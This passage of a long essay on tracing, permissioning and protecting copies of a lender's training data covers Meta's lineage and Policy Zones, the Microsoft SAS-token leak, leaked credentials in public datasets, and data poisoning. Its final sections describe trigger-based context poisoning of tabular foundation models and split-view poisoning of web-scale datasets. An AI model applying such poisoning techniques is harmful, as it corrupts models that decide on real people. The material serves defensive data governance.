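Other researchers measure how much two tables overlap. *Shape-Agnostic Table Overlap Discovery* (Lee, Naumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for the largest set of matching cells when the rows and columns of both tables can be reordered freely. The method ignores column names, so renaming "amount" would not hide the car-loan extract. In two tables of Olympic medals it matched 26 cells, while an earlier method that required the matches to form a rectangle found 18. But the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the size of the table, and the researchers prove that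 even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large tables.

Estimating the overlap takes less computation. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Guided Largest Table Overlap Size Estimation*, trained a model, ALORE, to predict the number of matching cells as a fraction of the smaller table. Its average error was 0.04 on Wikipedia tables and 0.03 on tables from the code-sharing site GitHub. They also tested it, without further training, on pairs of property-sales tables from different dates, in which some of the same homes reappear with new prices. This is closer to the lender's problem. The best earlier estimator was off by about 0.46 on these pairs. ALORE cut the error by up to 69%, which still leaves about 0.14. That is accurate enough to shortlist pairs for a full check, but not to decide whether a table is a copy.

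The lender can avoid most of this difficulty because it knows how its snapshots differ. If it leaves out the label column, which changes when a borrower defaults, an old application should have the same features in every snapshot. Versions of a table that people have edited freely for years would be harder to match. *The Past Still Matters* (2025), which proposes a system for searching old versions of tables, warns that two versions of one table can be arbitrarily different. Comparing each version with the next, instead of with today's table, keeps the differences small if nobody has deleted the versions in between.

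An auditor can compare text, such as loan officers' notes, line by line. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a tool that records the origin of each line in a training dataset and searches for those lines after someone edits the file. In a simulation that edited 10% of the text, deleted 5% and added 5% new lines, matching hashes recovered 85% to 87% of the original lines, roughly the share the simulation had left unchanged. Comparing embeddings recovered another 10% to 13%. Real editors may change text more than the simulation did.

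None of these methods can connect the feature table to the loan file, since a debt ratio such as 0.25 appears nowhere in the original.

### Tracing data as it moves

Meta tracks data through its web servers, data warehouse and AI systems. Its engineers illustrate this with the religious views that people enter on Facebook Dating, which Meta's rules bar it from using to personalise its other products. The tracking produces a lineage graph, in which each point is a dataset, feature or model, and each link means that data went from one to another. Meta collects the links in four ways.

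Static code analysis examines a program without running it. It simulates the code to work out, for example, that a field from the dating form ends up in a particular log. It also follows routes through code that never runs in practice, so some of the links it reports are false.

Privacy Probes, the second technique, check what happens in real requests. For a sample of them, the probes hold the incoming and outgoing data in memory and compare the two. Meta gives three examples:

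| Data received | Data written | Result | Confidence in the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | "Atheist" | Exact match | High |
| "Buddhist" | A longer record that includes "Buddhist" | Contains | High |
| "Catholic" and "Christian" | A count of 2 | No match | Low |

In the last example the data did flow from input to output, but the program had turned two words into a number. Matching would also miss the debt ratio of 0.25, an income rounded to a band, or an employer's name replaced by a code. Meta therefore also keeps pairs that don't match, as long as they come from the same request, and has people review them. Many of these pairs are false. A request that draws on four sources and writes to five logs has 20 pairs, and perhaps only three of them are real data flows.

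Sampling can also miss data flows that occur rarely. If the probes check 1% of requests (Meta doesn't give its rate), a data flow has to occur about 300 times before there is a 95% chance of catching it, by the same arithmetic as in R2D2. A job that runs once a month would take 25 years to reach that number, while a busy web form would reach it within minutes.

For the data warehouse, where most work happens in scheduled jobs, Meta reads the queries. Its query engines log every SQL statement they run, and an analyser extracts the tables and columns that each one reads and writes. The lender's feature job might contain this line:

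`INSERT INTO features SELECT loan_id, debts / income AS debt_ratio FROM warehouse_loans`

The text shows explicitly that debt_ratio comes from debts and income. The analyser never looks at the values, so it doesn't matter that they don't match.

This fails when a job reads a table with SQL and then writes the result with other code, because the log records the read but not the write. Meta solved this with a shared software library, PrivacyLib, which attaches the same key to a job's reads and writes so they can be matched later. Every system that handles the data has to include the library, and Meta's engineers say they have added it to all the relevant ones. The graph doesn't track data after it leaves those systems.

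The last source of links is the configuration file for each training job, which lists the input dataset and features and the output model. Of the four sources, this one takes an auditor the least work, because the job can't run without the file. The lender would also use it to find out which snapshot trained the model now scoring its applicants.

A graph of every flow is too big to read, so Meta's developers work outwards from a starting point such as the religion field. A tool follows the links until it reaches ones with low confidence. The developer, or an automatic rule, then rejects the datasets that don't hold religious data and accepts the rest. The search continues from the accepted datasets. Rejecting a dataset early removes everything downstream of it. The developers use the result to decide where to put Policy Zones, Meta's controls on how data may flow.

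Meta reports that this tool cut engineering work by orders of magnitude. Its engineers also say they measure how much of the company's data flow the graph covers, but they don't include that figure, whereas R2D2 comes with a count of what it misses.

### The catalogue that has to come first

Building a lineage graph requires a list of the data it will link. Before Meta could build one, it had to list its datasets, describe their structure and label what each field contained, which took several years. According to Meta (2025), this work began a decade earlier and involved thousands of engineers. The catalogue now describes over 100 million schemas in more than 100 data systems. A central inventory, OneCatalog, searches for systems that store data, registers them and gives each dataset a unique identifier.

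Meta first tried to label fields by scanning their values, but a 64-bit integer can be either a time or a user's ID. Field names can also be ambiguous. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which held a person's age in one system and the lifetime of a temporary file in another. Any labelling mistake carries over into the search for data flows and then into the controls that rely on that search. Meta now settles about 85% of cases with fixed rules and sends the rest to a language model, which takes roughly 400 times as much computing. People review the uncertain cases.

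Collecting the links was slow too. Meta first asked each system's team to report its own data flows, and made little progress until it supplied libraries that reported them automatically. Smaller companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the bottom layer of any lineage system as changing the programs that produce data so that they report what they do. The lineage system gets no reports from programs that haven't been changed.

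*Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that the graph had billions of links by June 2026. The lender doesn't need anything like this, because it has one important table and probably a few dozen jobs that touch it. Somebody could read all of the jobs' settings in a week. The lender could use a lighter tool for the SQL, such as *LINEAGEX* (2025), which extracts links between columns from a query log without connecting to the database. An outside auditor could therefore use it without access to any borrower's data.

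Lineage tools handle Python less well. Analysts often load a table with one library, reshape it with a second and train a model with a third, and *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) concludes that no good lineage tools exist for such combinations. Filling in the missing links afterwards is also difficult. *Relational Database Data Lineage Ontology* (2026) found only one earlier work that tried this for relational databases, and that work assumed that related columns have similar names.

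### An inventory for the lender

Suppose one of the lender's three analysts keeps her working copy in the lake's sandbox, the second downloaded his to a laptop, and the third uploaded hers to a cloud storage folder, or bucket, belonging to a vendor that wanted to test a fraud model. The lender could look for its copies as follows.

1. List every place that can hold data. The cloud provider's bill is a good start, because it includes storage that everyone has forgotten. Add database servers, backup systems, shared drives and every vendor that has ever received a file.
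2. Trace forwards from the production table, using the export job's settings, the SQL logs and the training configurations. Write down each table that a job writes, and then look for jobs that read that table.
3. Search all the stores from step 1 for application numbers. Cleaning and feature jobs change most other columns, but they usually keep this one, since the lender needs it to match a row to an applicant. Where many numbers match, compare the other columns too.
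4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3. A table that turns up only in the search has no recorded origin, and someone should find out who made it. A table that turns up only in the trace may hold totals without application numbers, or may no longer exist.
5. Look in the access logs for accounts that read most of the table when no known job wrote the data anywhere, and ask their owners what they did with it.

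Step 3 searches on one column, whereas R2D2 requires all of the smaller table's columns to match. A one-column search will also find tables that aren't copies, such as the payment records, but an auditor looking for borrowers' data would want to know about those anyway.

| Copies | Found by comparing contents? | Found by tracing? |
|---|---|---|
| Lake file (1) | Yes, most reliably just after the nightly export | Yes, from the export job's settings |
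| Warehouse table (1) | Yes, by application number and any columns that cleaning left alone | Yes, from the SQL log |
| Feature table (1) | Yes, but only by application number | Yes, if the job uses SQL or logs its own writes |
| Monthly snapshots (12) | Yes, by matching the feature table without the label | Only for months whose logs still exist |
| Copy in the sandbox (1) | Yes, unless the analyst dropped the application number and changed most of the rest | The read, but often not the write |
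| Copy on a laptop (1) | No | The read only |
| Copy in a vendor's bucket (1) | No | The read only |

The snapshots best show why it helps to use both methods. If the lender keeps its logs for 90 days, tracing will find about three of the twelve snapshots. Comparing contents finds all of them but doesn't show which model each one was used to train.

Shah and colleagues suggest running their comparison every month, and the lender could do so just before it retrains. Later runs take less work than the first inventory because only new or altered tables need checking against the others.

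Neither method finds the copies on the laptop and in the vendor's bucket, because the scan doesn't reach them and no logged job wrote them. The lake's access log shows only that an analyst's account read 10 million rows one afternoon in May. The second analyst may remember the download, and software that scans company laptops for application numbers could find the file even if he doesn't. If the third analyst has left and the log has expired, the vendor may be the only party that knows about its copy. The lender can ask the vendor to confirm what it holds, including backups, but can't check the answer.

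## Controlling who can read, change and use each copy

Permissions belong to a store, not to the data in it, so a copy takes on the permissions of wherever it is stored. Once the third analyst had uploaded her copy to the vendor's bucket, the vendor decided who could open it. Copies that stay inside the company have the same problem.

### How a copy loses its permissions

A permission is a setting in a storage system that lets an account perform a specific action, such as reading a file or overwriting a table. To copy data, an account needs permission to read the source and permission to write to the destination. The system checks both, but it doesn't compare who can read the source with who can read the destination. If five administrators can read the lender's production table and two hundred employees can read the reporting area of its warehouse, an authorised job can pass both checks and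 copy the table into the reporting area, where all two hundred employees can read it.

Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, does not copy a file's access control list, which names the accounts that can use the file, according to AWS's *CopyObject* reference page. The new copy is private unless whoever makes it chooses otherwise. However, a bucket's owner can also grant access to everything in the bucket, and that grant covers the copy as soon as it arrives. Owners can turn off the lists for individual files, in which case only the wider rules apply.

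Copying can also remove the rules that protect single columns. Snowflake's *Understanding Column-level Security*, from the documentation of a widely used data warehouse, describes masking policies, which hide a column's values from users who query it without the right role. In one example, users with the payroll role see real social security numbers and everyone else sees asterisks. The stored values don't change. Even the table's owner can't see the real values by default, because a separate security officer controls the policy. But Snowflake warns that users whose role lets them see the real values can insert them into a column without a policy, where anyone with access to the new table can read them.

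Training pipelines are prone to exposing masked data because the job that computes features has to see real values. If a lender masks incomes in its warehouse, it still has to exempt the feature job so that the job can compute debt ratios. If the job also writes the unmasked incomes to the feature table, every data scientist who can read the table can see them.

But if the exemption were removed, the feature job would copy masked values into the training data, and the model would learn from them. A masking policy must return the column's data type, so a masked income might appear as 0 or as an empty value.

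### The lender's yearly risk

Suppose each of the lender's 18 copies has a 1% chance per year of exposure, meaning that someone with no right to see the copy gets access to it. The 1% is only an illustration. If the exposures are independent, the chance that all 18 copies stay safe for a year is 0.99¹⁸, and the chance that at least one does not is

1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 16.5%

If the lender never deletes a snapshot, it will have 42 copies after three years, and the yearly chance will be 34.4%.

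Some copies are riskier than others. Suppose the 15 copies in the pipeline each have a 0.2% chance of exposure and the three analysts' copies each have a 5% chance. The chance that at least one copy is exposed is then 16.8%, about the same as before, but deleting the analysts' copies would cut it to 3.0%. If every copy had a 1% chance, the same deletion would lower it only to 14.0%. The lender would therefore gain more from finding out which copies are poorly protected than from counting the copies exactly.

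The assumption of independence is also wrong because copies share credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof that the holder is allowed in. If one key opens the storage account that holds the lake file and the twelve snapshots, a thief who gets that key has all 13 copies.

Sharing one key across all 18 copies would, taken alone, make an exposure less likely but larger. If each key has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of any exposure is 16.5% with separate keys and 1% with a shared key. But a key that opens everything tends to end up in many places, such as job settings, scripts and notebooks. If 18 places hold the shared key and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 16.5% again, and any leak exposes every copy. The average number of copies exposed in a year rises from 0.18 to about 3.

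One exposed copy is enough to reveal the income of the woman with the car loan, so exposing the other 17 adds little harm. The other copies matter more if the key also allows writing, because an attacker could then alter all of them and leave the lender with no clean copy to compare against. Giving each job its own key, which opens only what that job needs, makes a breach of one copy less likely to expose the others. A few administrators would still be able to open every copy.

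### Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure

In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published code and models for image recognition on GitHub, with a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Wiz, the cloud security company that discovered the problem, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link gave access to the entire storage account. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

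The link included a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed piece of text in a web address that grants access to anyone who has the link. The token's creator chooses what it gives access to, what its holder can do there and when it expires. This one gave full control of the whole account and was valid until 2051, so anyone with the link could have deleted or overwritten the files as well as read them. Wiz points out that the models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so someone could also have used them to attack the people who downloaded them.

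| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The token first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | The expiry date changes to 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft invalidates the token |
| 7 July 2023 | A new token replaces the old one on GitHub |
| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft finishes investigating the possible impact |
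| 18 September 2023 | Both companies publish their accounts |

The link was public for nearly three years, though it was originally set to expire after less than 15 months. The day after it expired, someone extended it by 30 years. Neither company explains why, but the download link had just stopped working, and a distant expiry date would keep that from happening again.

Microsoft's administrators had no list of tokens where they could have found this one. When a user creates a token of this type, their browser fetches the storage account's key and signs the token with it. Azure doesn't record the token's creation or store the token, and the account still looks private. Administrators can log token use, but they have to turn on logging for each storage account and pay for it, and the log won't show unused tokens. The only way to cancel a token is to replace the account's key, which also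 disables every other token signed with that key.

In Microsoft's (2023) narrower account of the damage, the backups belonged to two former employees, and the messages were between them and their colleagues. Microsoft says the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, but doesn't mention the passwords that Wiz found. Neither company reports that anyone besides Wiz used the link to reach the private data.

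Microsoft also disclosed that its scanner had already found the link. The company regularly searches its public repositories for tokens like this one, but it had wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive.

Microsoft says the feature had no vulnerability and that customers need to create and handle tokens properly, while Wiz considers tokens for a whole account unsafe for sharing anything outside a company. The feature did work as designed, but I think Wiz has the stronger argument, because careful handling is hard to enforce when administrators can't see which tokens exist.

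Microsoft recommends that tokens give access to as little as possible and expire within an hour. An hour is too short for a download link in a public repository. Wiz's suggestion of a separate storage account for shared files fits that case better, because even a badly configured token would then give access only to files meant for outsiders. For temporary sharing, Wiz recommends a type of token that lasts at most seven days and is tied to its creator's identity. If the lender's third analyst had sent the vendor a link with this type of token instead of uploading a file, the lender would have a record of who shared the data, though the vendor could still have kept whatever it downloaded.

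### Working keys in public training data

Credentials can also leak as part of the data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. The search covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, sells software that finds leaked credentials, so it benefits if readers are alarmed. But it tested whether the credentials worked and shared the findings with Hugging Face before publishing.

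Many of these credentials open nothing important. Of the 8,594 working database logins, most seem to belong to tutorials and side projects. The median MongoDB database held only 2.8 MB, though 94 databases held more than 1 GB, and the largest held 617.7 GB. Other keys opened 51.7 TB of cloud storage in buckets whose owners had blocked public access. Ayrey estimates that one credential gave access to personal information on about 3.7% of the world's population, which would be roughly 300 million people, but left the details for a later post. In most of its impact checks, the team looked only at sizes and other metadata, so it can't say how much of the stored data was sensitive.

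The credentials that allowed writing included 237 Hugging Face tokens, 318 tokens for publishing packaged software on Docker Hub and 223 GitHub tokens with full write access to code. Someone who found one could change what other people download and, with a Hugging Face token, possibly what they train on.

One working key was tied to a lending company in Brazil. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, the conversation became part of a public dataset of chats, and the key then appeared in about 18 mirrored copies. The company can make every copy of the key useless by cancelling it, but it could not do the same for copies of a borrower's income.

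The hypothetical lender has a similar risk in its analysts' working files. If a notebook contains the password to the data warehouse, anyone who receives a copy of the notebook can log in to the warehouse. The lender should search these files for credentials before sharing them, and preferably keep passwords out of notebooks altogether.

### Credentials inside model-building platforms

Many teams train models on a platform that runs the training jobs and stores the results, and this platform needs access to their data lake. According to Microsoft, a team using Azure Machine Learning can save a connection to a storage account in two ways. With credential-based access, the platform keeps a key or token so that developers don't have to put it in their scripts. With identity-based access, the platform keeps no credential, and the storage service checks the account of the person or job requesting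 the data.

Saved credentials are convenient, but more people can retrieve them than a team may expect. Microsoft's *Authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other Azure services* warns that other workspace users with sufficient permission can retrieve them. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which roles have that permission. One page includes anyone with the Reader role, while Microsoft elsewhere lists three built-in roles, including the standard data scientist role but not Reader. Either way, if the lender saved the key to its whole storage account so that one project could read one snapshot, the project's data scientists could probably use that key to open all twelve snapshots.

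An outsider who steals a data scientist's login may get the same access. Hawkins and Thompson, who work for an IBM team that simulates attacks for customers, warn in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* that stolen logins to these platforms can expose training data and the data lakes behind it. Identity-based access would limit the damage if the lender kept each identity's permissions narrow, for example by letting the training job read only the newest snapshot.

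### Why access control isn't enough

Even perfect access control only determines who can open a store, not how they use the data. The lender might want a data scientist to use incomes to predict defaults but not to choose who gets credit card offers. An access list can't express this, because the same person reads the same table in both cases. Under a similar rule in European data protection law, called purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them.

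A 2021 document by Facebook's privacy engineers shows how hard this can be to enforce. Motherboard, which obtained the document and reported on it in 2022, quotes the engineers as saying they had built systems with "open borders". They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" They wrote that without adequate control over how its systems used data, Facebook couldn't confidently promise regulators that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose.

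Facebook denied that the document showed it was breaking the law. A spokesperson said the document left out the company's extensive processes and controls, and that it described technical solutions Facebook was building to extend them. Company representatives also told Motherboard that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data, though some data carried a flag showing that the user had opted out of its use for advertising. The document is still good evidence of the technical problem, because the engineers were writing for colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, except perhaps to get funding for a solution.

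Meta, Facebook's parent company, later said access lists had not worked because engineers had to physically separate data so that each dataset had only one purpose, and keep auditing the code and permissions as both changed. Using lineage to identify datasets that needed protection helped at small scale, but people still had to audit many datasets one by one, and the checks did not happen in real time.

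### Information flow control

Meta adopted information flow control, which enforces restrictions on data as programs move and transform it, not only when someone accesses a data store. Each dataset has a label describing its restrictions. When a program combines datasets, the result must be at least as restricted as each of them.

*Flowsh* (2026), which applies the method to software agents, gives a small example. If users A, B and C can read one dataset, and B, C and D can read another, only B and C can read data derived from both. The same rule works for purposes:

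allowed(result) ⊆ allowed(first source) ∩ allowed(second source)

Suppose the lender may use loan applications for credit scoring and fraud detection, and payment records for credit scoring and debt collection. A feature table that combines them may be used only for credit scoring. If someone later adds a credit bureau's report that the lender may use only for fraud detection, the table has no permitted purpose, and the lender has to leave the report out or get permission for a wider use.

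Meta calls its version Policy Zones and describes how it works in the company's data warehouse, using records of when people sent messages as an example. A comparable example for the lender would be a job that reads loan applications and writes debt ratios to a feature table.

1. An engineer attaches a label to the source. Meta's example is `MESSAGING_DATA`, and the lender might use `LOAN_DATA`. A central configuration lists the purposes that the label allows, and Meta restricts who can create, attach or remove labels.
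2. When a job submits an SQL query, a parser extracts its inputs and outputs, much as Meta's lineage tools do, but before the query runs.
3. A policy service checks the planned flow. The job's purpose has to be one that every source allows, and the destination table has to carry the sources' labels. For some data, the service also checks that the job tests whether each user has consented.
4. If the flow passes, the policy service issues a token with a cryptographic signature that records the decision. The job's software passes the token along when it requests the data.
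5. The warehouse's permission service examines the token before it allows access. Previously, it received a request to read one table and a separate request to write another, and it had no way to connect them. The token tells it that the read is part of an approved flow.

The token is signed because it passes through the software requesting the data. Without a signature, a faulty or malicious job could attach its own approval.

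A training workflow that reads a labelled table also takes on the label, and passes it to the model and any temporary tables it writes. Engineers can set the label themselves or attach it to a "model type", Meta's term for a model's business purpose, such as filtering spam messages. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) adds that a training job using protected data starts only if every dataset it needs is permitted for the job's purpose. At the lender, the monthly default model would run as usual, but a marketing model would stop before it read any rows. The restriction would also apply to any model that later used the default model as its starting point.

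Because the check runs once per job rather than once per row, it is fast, but a wrong label on a table affects every row in it.

Switching on enforcement without warning would break jobs that people depend on, so Meta first runs new rules in a logging mode, which records violations without blocking them. For each violation, engineers add the label to the destination if the use is allowed and block the flow if it isn't. If the restricted data doesn't reach the output, they mark the flow as reclassified, and the label isn't carried any further. Once they have dealt with all the violations, they turn on enforcement, which blocks any new flow that breaks the rule.

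### Labels that spread too far

A rule that only adds restrictions will eventually restrict too much. Suppose the lender labels its loan table, and a monitoring job counts the table's rows every night and writes the count to a status table. The status table gets the label because the count came from loan data. Every other job reads the status table before it starts, to check that the night's data has arrived, so each one passes the label to its own output. Within a day or so, even unrelated tables, such as the stationery budget, are labelled as loan data.

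This is known as label creep or label explosion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that labels are useless when every piece of data has every label. The problem is worse with language models because nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced an answer. The only safe option is to apply the labels of everything the model was given to its answer. If the lender's staff used a language model to search the loan officers' notes and it was given passages about ten borrowers, its answer would inherit the restrictions on all ten, even if the model used only one passage. The paper suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output contains about each source, but this is still a research proposal.

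A mistaken label spreads in the same way, so confusion over a field like Meta's "age" can restrict a whole pipeline.

Reclassification is the main remedy. Depending on the label, Meta may allow it after a routine review by a human expert, when another privacy system protects the data, or after a transformation that hides individuals, such as adding a carefully measured amount of random noise to totals. The lender could reclassify the row count, since nobody can learn anything about a borrower from a number like 10,000,000. It should be more careful with a table of average incomes by postcode, because some postcodes might have only one applicant.

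Meta first tried to avoid reclassification by writing detailed rules that covered the exceptions. Engineers found it very hard to understand why the system had blocked their jobs, so Meta switched to simple labels and moved the difficult cases into the reclassification process. This makes daily work easier, but much of the protection then depends on the approved exceptions. An auditor should read them closely, because one bad exception removes the label from everything downstream. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Waye (2025), an engineer on the project, lists avoiding label creep and managing reclassification among the design challenges.

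### How well the method works

Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. These figures show how much the system checks, but not how often it misses a forbidden flow or blocks a legitimate one, so someone outside the company can't tell from them whether the data is under control.

Meta reports that connecting Policy Zones to its main systems took years, and that meeting a complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. The checks were too slow for its busiest systems until several rounds of changes made them ten times more efficient.

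Jobs that transform data with ordinary code instead of SQL are a known gap here, as they are for lineage. For some of these jobs, Meta has gone back to keeping data in separate stores, the approach that Policy Zones was supposed to replace.

Independent research supports the claim that a database can enforce such rules with little overhead. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) describes a tool built at Columbia University that rewrites a query so that the database tests a rule while it computes the answer. In the paper's example, a program that prepares tax returns must not deduct more than half the cost of a meal, and the rewritten query leaves out any row that breaks this rule. The lender could use a similar rule to require that every figure in a report combines data from at least 20 applicants.

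In tests on five database engines, the rewritten queries took about as long as the originals. Recording the full provenance of every result can slow queries by from 20% to a factor of 10,000. The tool avoids this slowdown by computing only what the rule needs, but it doesn't yet support every kind of query, and it processes each query separately.

*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out that someone can still get around the rule by combining several permitted answers to work out a forbidden one. Suppose an analyst asks for the average income of 50 borrowers and gets 40,000, then asks for the average of the same group without the woman with the car loan and gets 39,800. Both answers combine more than 20 people, but the analyst can now calculate her income as 50 × 40,000 − 49 × 39,800 = 49,800. To prevent this, the lender would have to keep track of earlier answers, including those the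 analyst had saved in a spreadsheet or a Python script. *Agentic Data Environments* argues that a restriction should apply in the same way wherever the information goes, but presents this as a goal for future systems.

### What the lender can do

The lender doesn't need its own Policy Zones, because some commercial warehouses now offer a simpler version. Snowflake's *Automatic tag propagation with user-defined tags* describes labels that follow data from one table into another, or into virtual copies based on a table, and bring their masking policies with them. The feature became generally available in May 2025, according to Snowflake's *Data Governance release notes* (2025). To limit label creep, an administrator can add a special Snowflake tag that stops further labels from spreading to an object.

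This would fix the leak from the masked warehouse table to the feature table. If the lender tagged the income column, the tag and its masking policy would follow the incomes into the new table. But the policy would not control what an authorised person uses the incomes for, and it works only inside the warehouse.

| Copies | Would a warehouse tag protect it? | What else the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
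| Lake file (1) | No, it exists before the data reaches the warehouse | Limit reading to data engineers and the loading job |
| Warehouse table (1) | Yes, once someone tags it | Review which roles see unmasked values |
| Feature table (1) | Yes, if the feature job runs inside the warehouse | Leave out raw incomes if the model needs only ratios |
| Monthly snapshots (12) | No, they are exported files | Let only the training job read them, and nobody change them |
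| Copy in the sandbox (1) | No, it is a file in the lake | Limit access to the analyst and set a deletion date |
| Copy on a laptop (1) | No | Delete it and restrict bulk downloads |
| Copy in a vendor's bucket (1) | No | Ask the vendor to delete it, and share less data next time |

Tags would protect only two of the 18 copies, so the lender still has to set permissions store by store for most of the others. The snapshots are a good place to start, because all twelve need the same rules and can share one bucket. The lender can keep that bucket separate from the rest of the lake, give the training job its own identity, and remove everyone else's standing access. A data scientist who needs to repeat the March run could then request a few days' read access to the March snapshot.

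## How copies open the way to poisoning and tampering

Anyone who can change the lender's training file can influence its next model, so a rule against editing snapshots protects future applicants as well as the people already in the file. The lender might never notice if someone broke the rule, because a copy usually has fewer safeguards than the table it came from.

### Why a copy can be easier to alter than its source

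Suppose someone wants to make 300 defaulted loans look repaid. In the production database, validation rules can reject a loan marked "repaid" with money still outstanding, and a transaction log records every change. The collections team would also notice that 300 names were missing from its call list, and the accounts would show repayments that never reached the bank.

A training file may have none of these protections. A Parquet file records that a column contains text, but not that a repaid loan must have a balance of zero. The storage service may log that an account replaced the file, but the log entry doesn't show which rows changed. Nobody uses the file to call borrowers or balance the books, and the training job fits the model to whatever it reads.

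OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, links the problem to how companies organise data science. Data science usually happens outside regular application development, but it uses real records. In most other software projects, only the live system holds sensitive data, so companies tend to put their security controls there.

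Automated data checks offer limited protection. Bitton and colleagues say research pipelines typically have no validation step. Production pipelines do have one, but it runs after the data leaves the lake and before software computes the features. At the lender, such a check would miss any change to the feature table or the snapshot. It would probably also miss 300 false labels in the lake file, because it tests for statistical shifts and these labels are only 0.003% of the rows.

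On the other hand, far fewer people can write to a copy than to the source. According to *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021), companies typically keep training data confidential and well protected, and attackers get their opening when models are retrained on data from live use. Anyone can add a row to the lender's production table by applying for a loan, while only a few jobs and engineers can write to the feature table. An outsider would therefore find it easier to poison the source. The copies are a more likely target for an insider, or for someone who has found a key or a link like Microsoft's, which let anyone overwrite files. *When AI Meets Wall Street* notes that attacks on labels and features require more access to upstream data than attacks that add new records.

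### The four stores that feed the next model

All 18 copies can expose a borrower's data, but only four of them feed the next training run: the lake file, the warehouse table, the feature table and the newest snapshot. If each has a 1% chance per year of unauthorised alteration, and the chances are independent, the chance that someone alters at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

The same invented 1% gave a 16.5% chance of exposure across all 18 copies. Deleting the three analysts' copies would reduce that risk but leave the risk of poisoning at 3.9%. Saving two intermediate tables in each run would raise the poisoning risk to 5.9% if later steps read those tables. The production table can also be poisoned, so 3.9% is only the risk from the copies.

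The other 14 copies can affect the model if their data goes back into training. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends keeping old versions of training data and models so that a company can return to a good one after an attack. If the lender recovered from an attack by retraining on its March snapshot, any alteration to that snapshot would affect the new model. An analyst's copy would also matter if she corrected some labels in it and a colleague loaded them into the feature table.

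Timing also affects the risk. The nightly export overwrites the lake file, so an attacker's edit has an effect only if another job reads the file before the next export. An attacker who knows the schedule can edit the file just before that job runs.

Some newer models remove this delay. A tabular foundation model comes already trained and reads a set of labelled example rows, called its context, whenever it makes a prediction. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports tests on two such models that poisoned only the context. With 2% of the context poisoned, both models gave the attacker's chosen answer every time a trigger appeared in the input. Even with 20% poisoned, they were right about more than 99.8% of ordinary rows. A conventional XGBoost model, trained beforehand on clean rows, was unaffected because it didn't read the context. If the lender switched to a foundation model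 that used the feature table as context, an edit to the table could affect the decision on the next applicant without any retraining.

### Poisoned sources and altered copies

How far a change spreads depends on where someone makes it. Suppose the lender's jobs rebuild the lake file, warehouse table and feature table every night, and an attacker marks 300 loans that defaulted in March as "repaid". The table below leaves out the analysts' copies.

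| Where and when the attacker changes the labels | Copies with false labels on 31 December | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Production table, mid-May | 11: lake file, warehouse table, feature table and eight snapshots | Current copies agree with production, but the March and April snapshots don't |
| Feature table, mid-May | None, because the next rebuild overwrites them | A mismatch with production that lasts less than a day |
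| Feature table, just before the May snapshot | 1: the May snapshot | The May snapshot disagrees with production |
| May snapshot, before training | 1: the May snapshot | The May snapshot disagrees with production |

A poisoned source affects all eight models the lender trains from May to December, while an altered May snapshot affects only one. Poisoning in the source is also harder to detect, because every later copy repeats the false labels, so comparing the December snapshot with the production table would find nothing wrong.

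Older copies can help here. The April snapshot still shows the 300 defaults, so the lender could list every loan that has since changed from "defaulted" to "repaid" and look for a matching payment. Some of these changes will be genuine, since late borrowers sometimes pay what they owe. But this check wouldn't catch the fraud ring with the fictitious employer, because its applications were already poisoned when they arrived and there is no earlier version of those rows to compare them with.

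To catch an altered copy, the lender could rerun its feature code on production data from the moment of the snapshot, for example from a backup, and compare the result with the snapshot row by row. If the data came from a different time, genuine payments made in between would show up as differences. This comparison finds a single changed row among 10 million, which a statistical check can't do. It fails if the attacker changed the feature code instead of the data, because rerunning the same code would produce the same wrong values.

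### Split-view and frontrunning poisoning

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two attacks on public datasets, which they called split-view and frontrunning poisoning. Their paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, is the best-known study of how an attacker can exploit the time between readings of the same data.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. Image collections are often too large, or too legally risky, to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish each image's address with a caption, and users download the images themselves. A user may therefore get a different image from the one the maintainer saw. Some addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and fill with new images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of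 about 400 million images.

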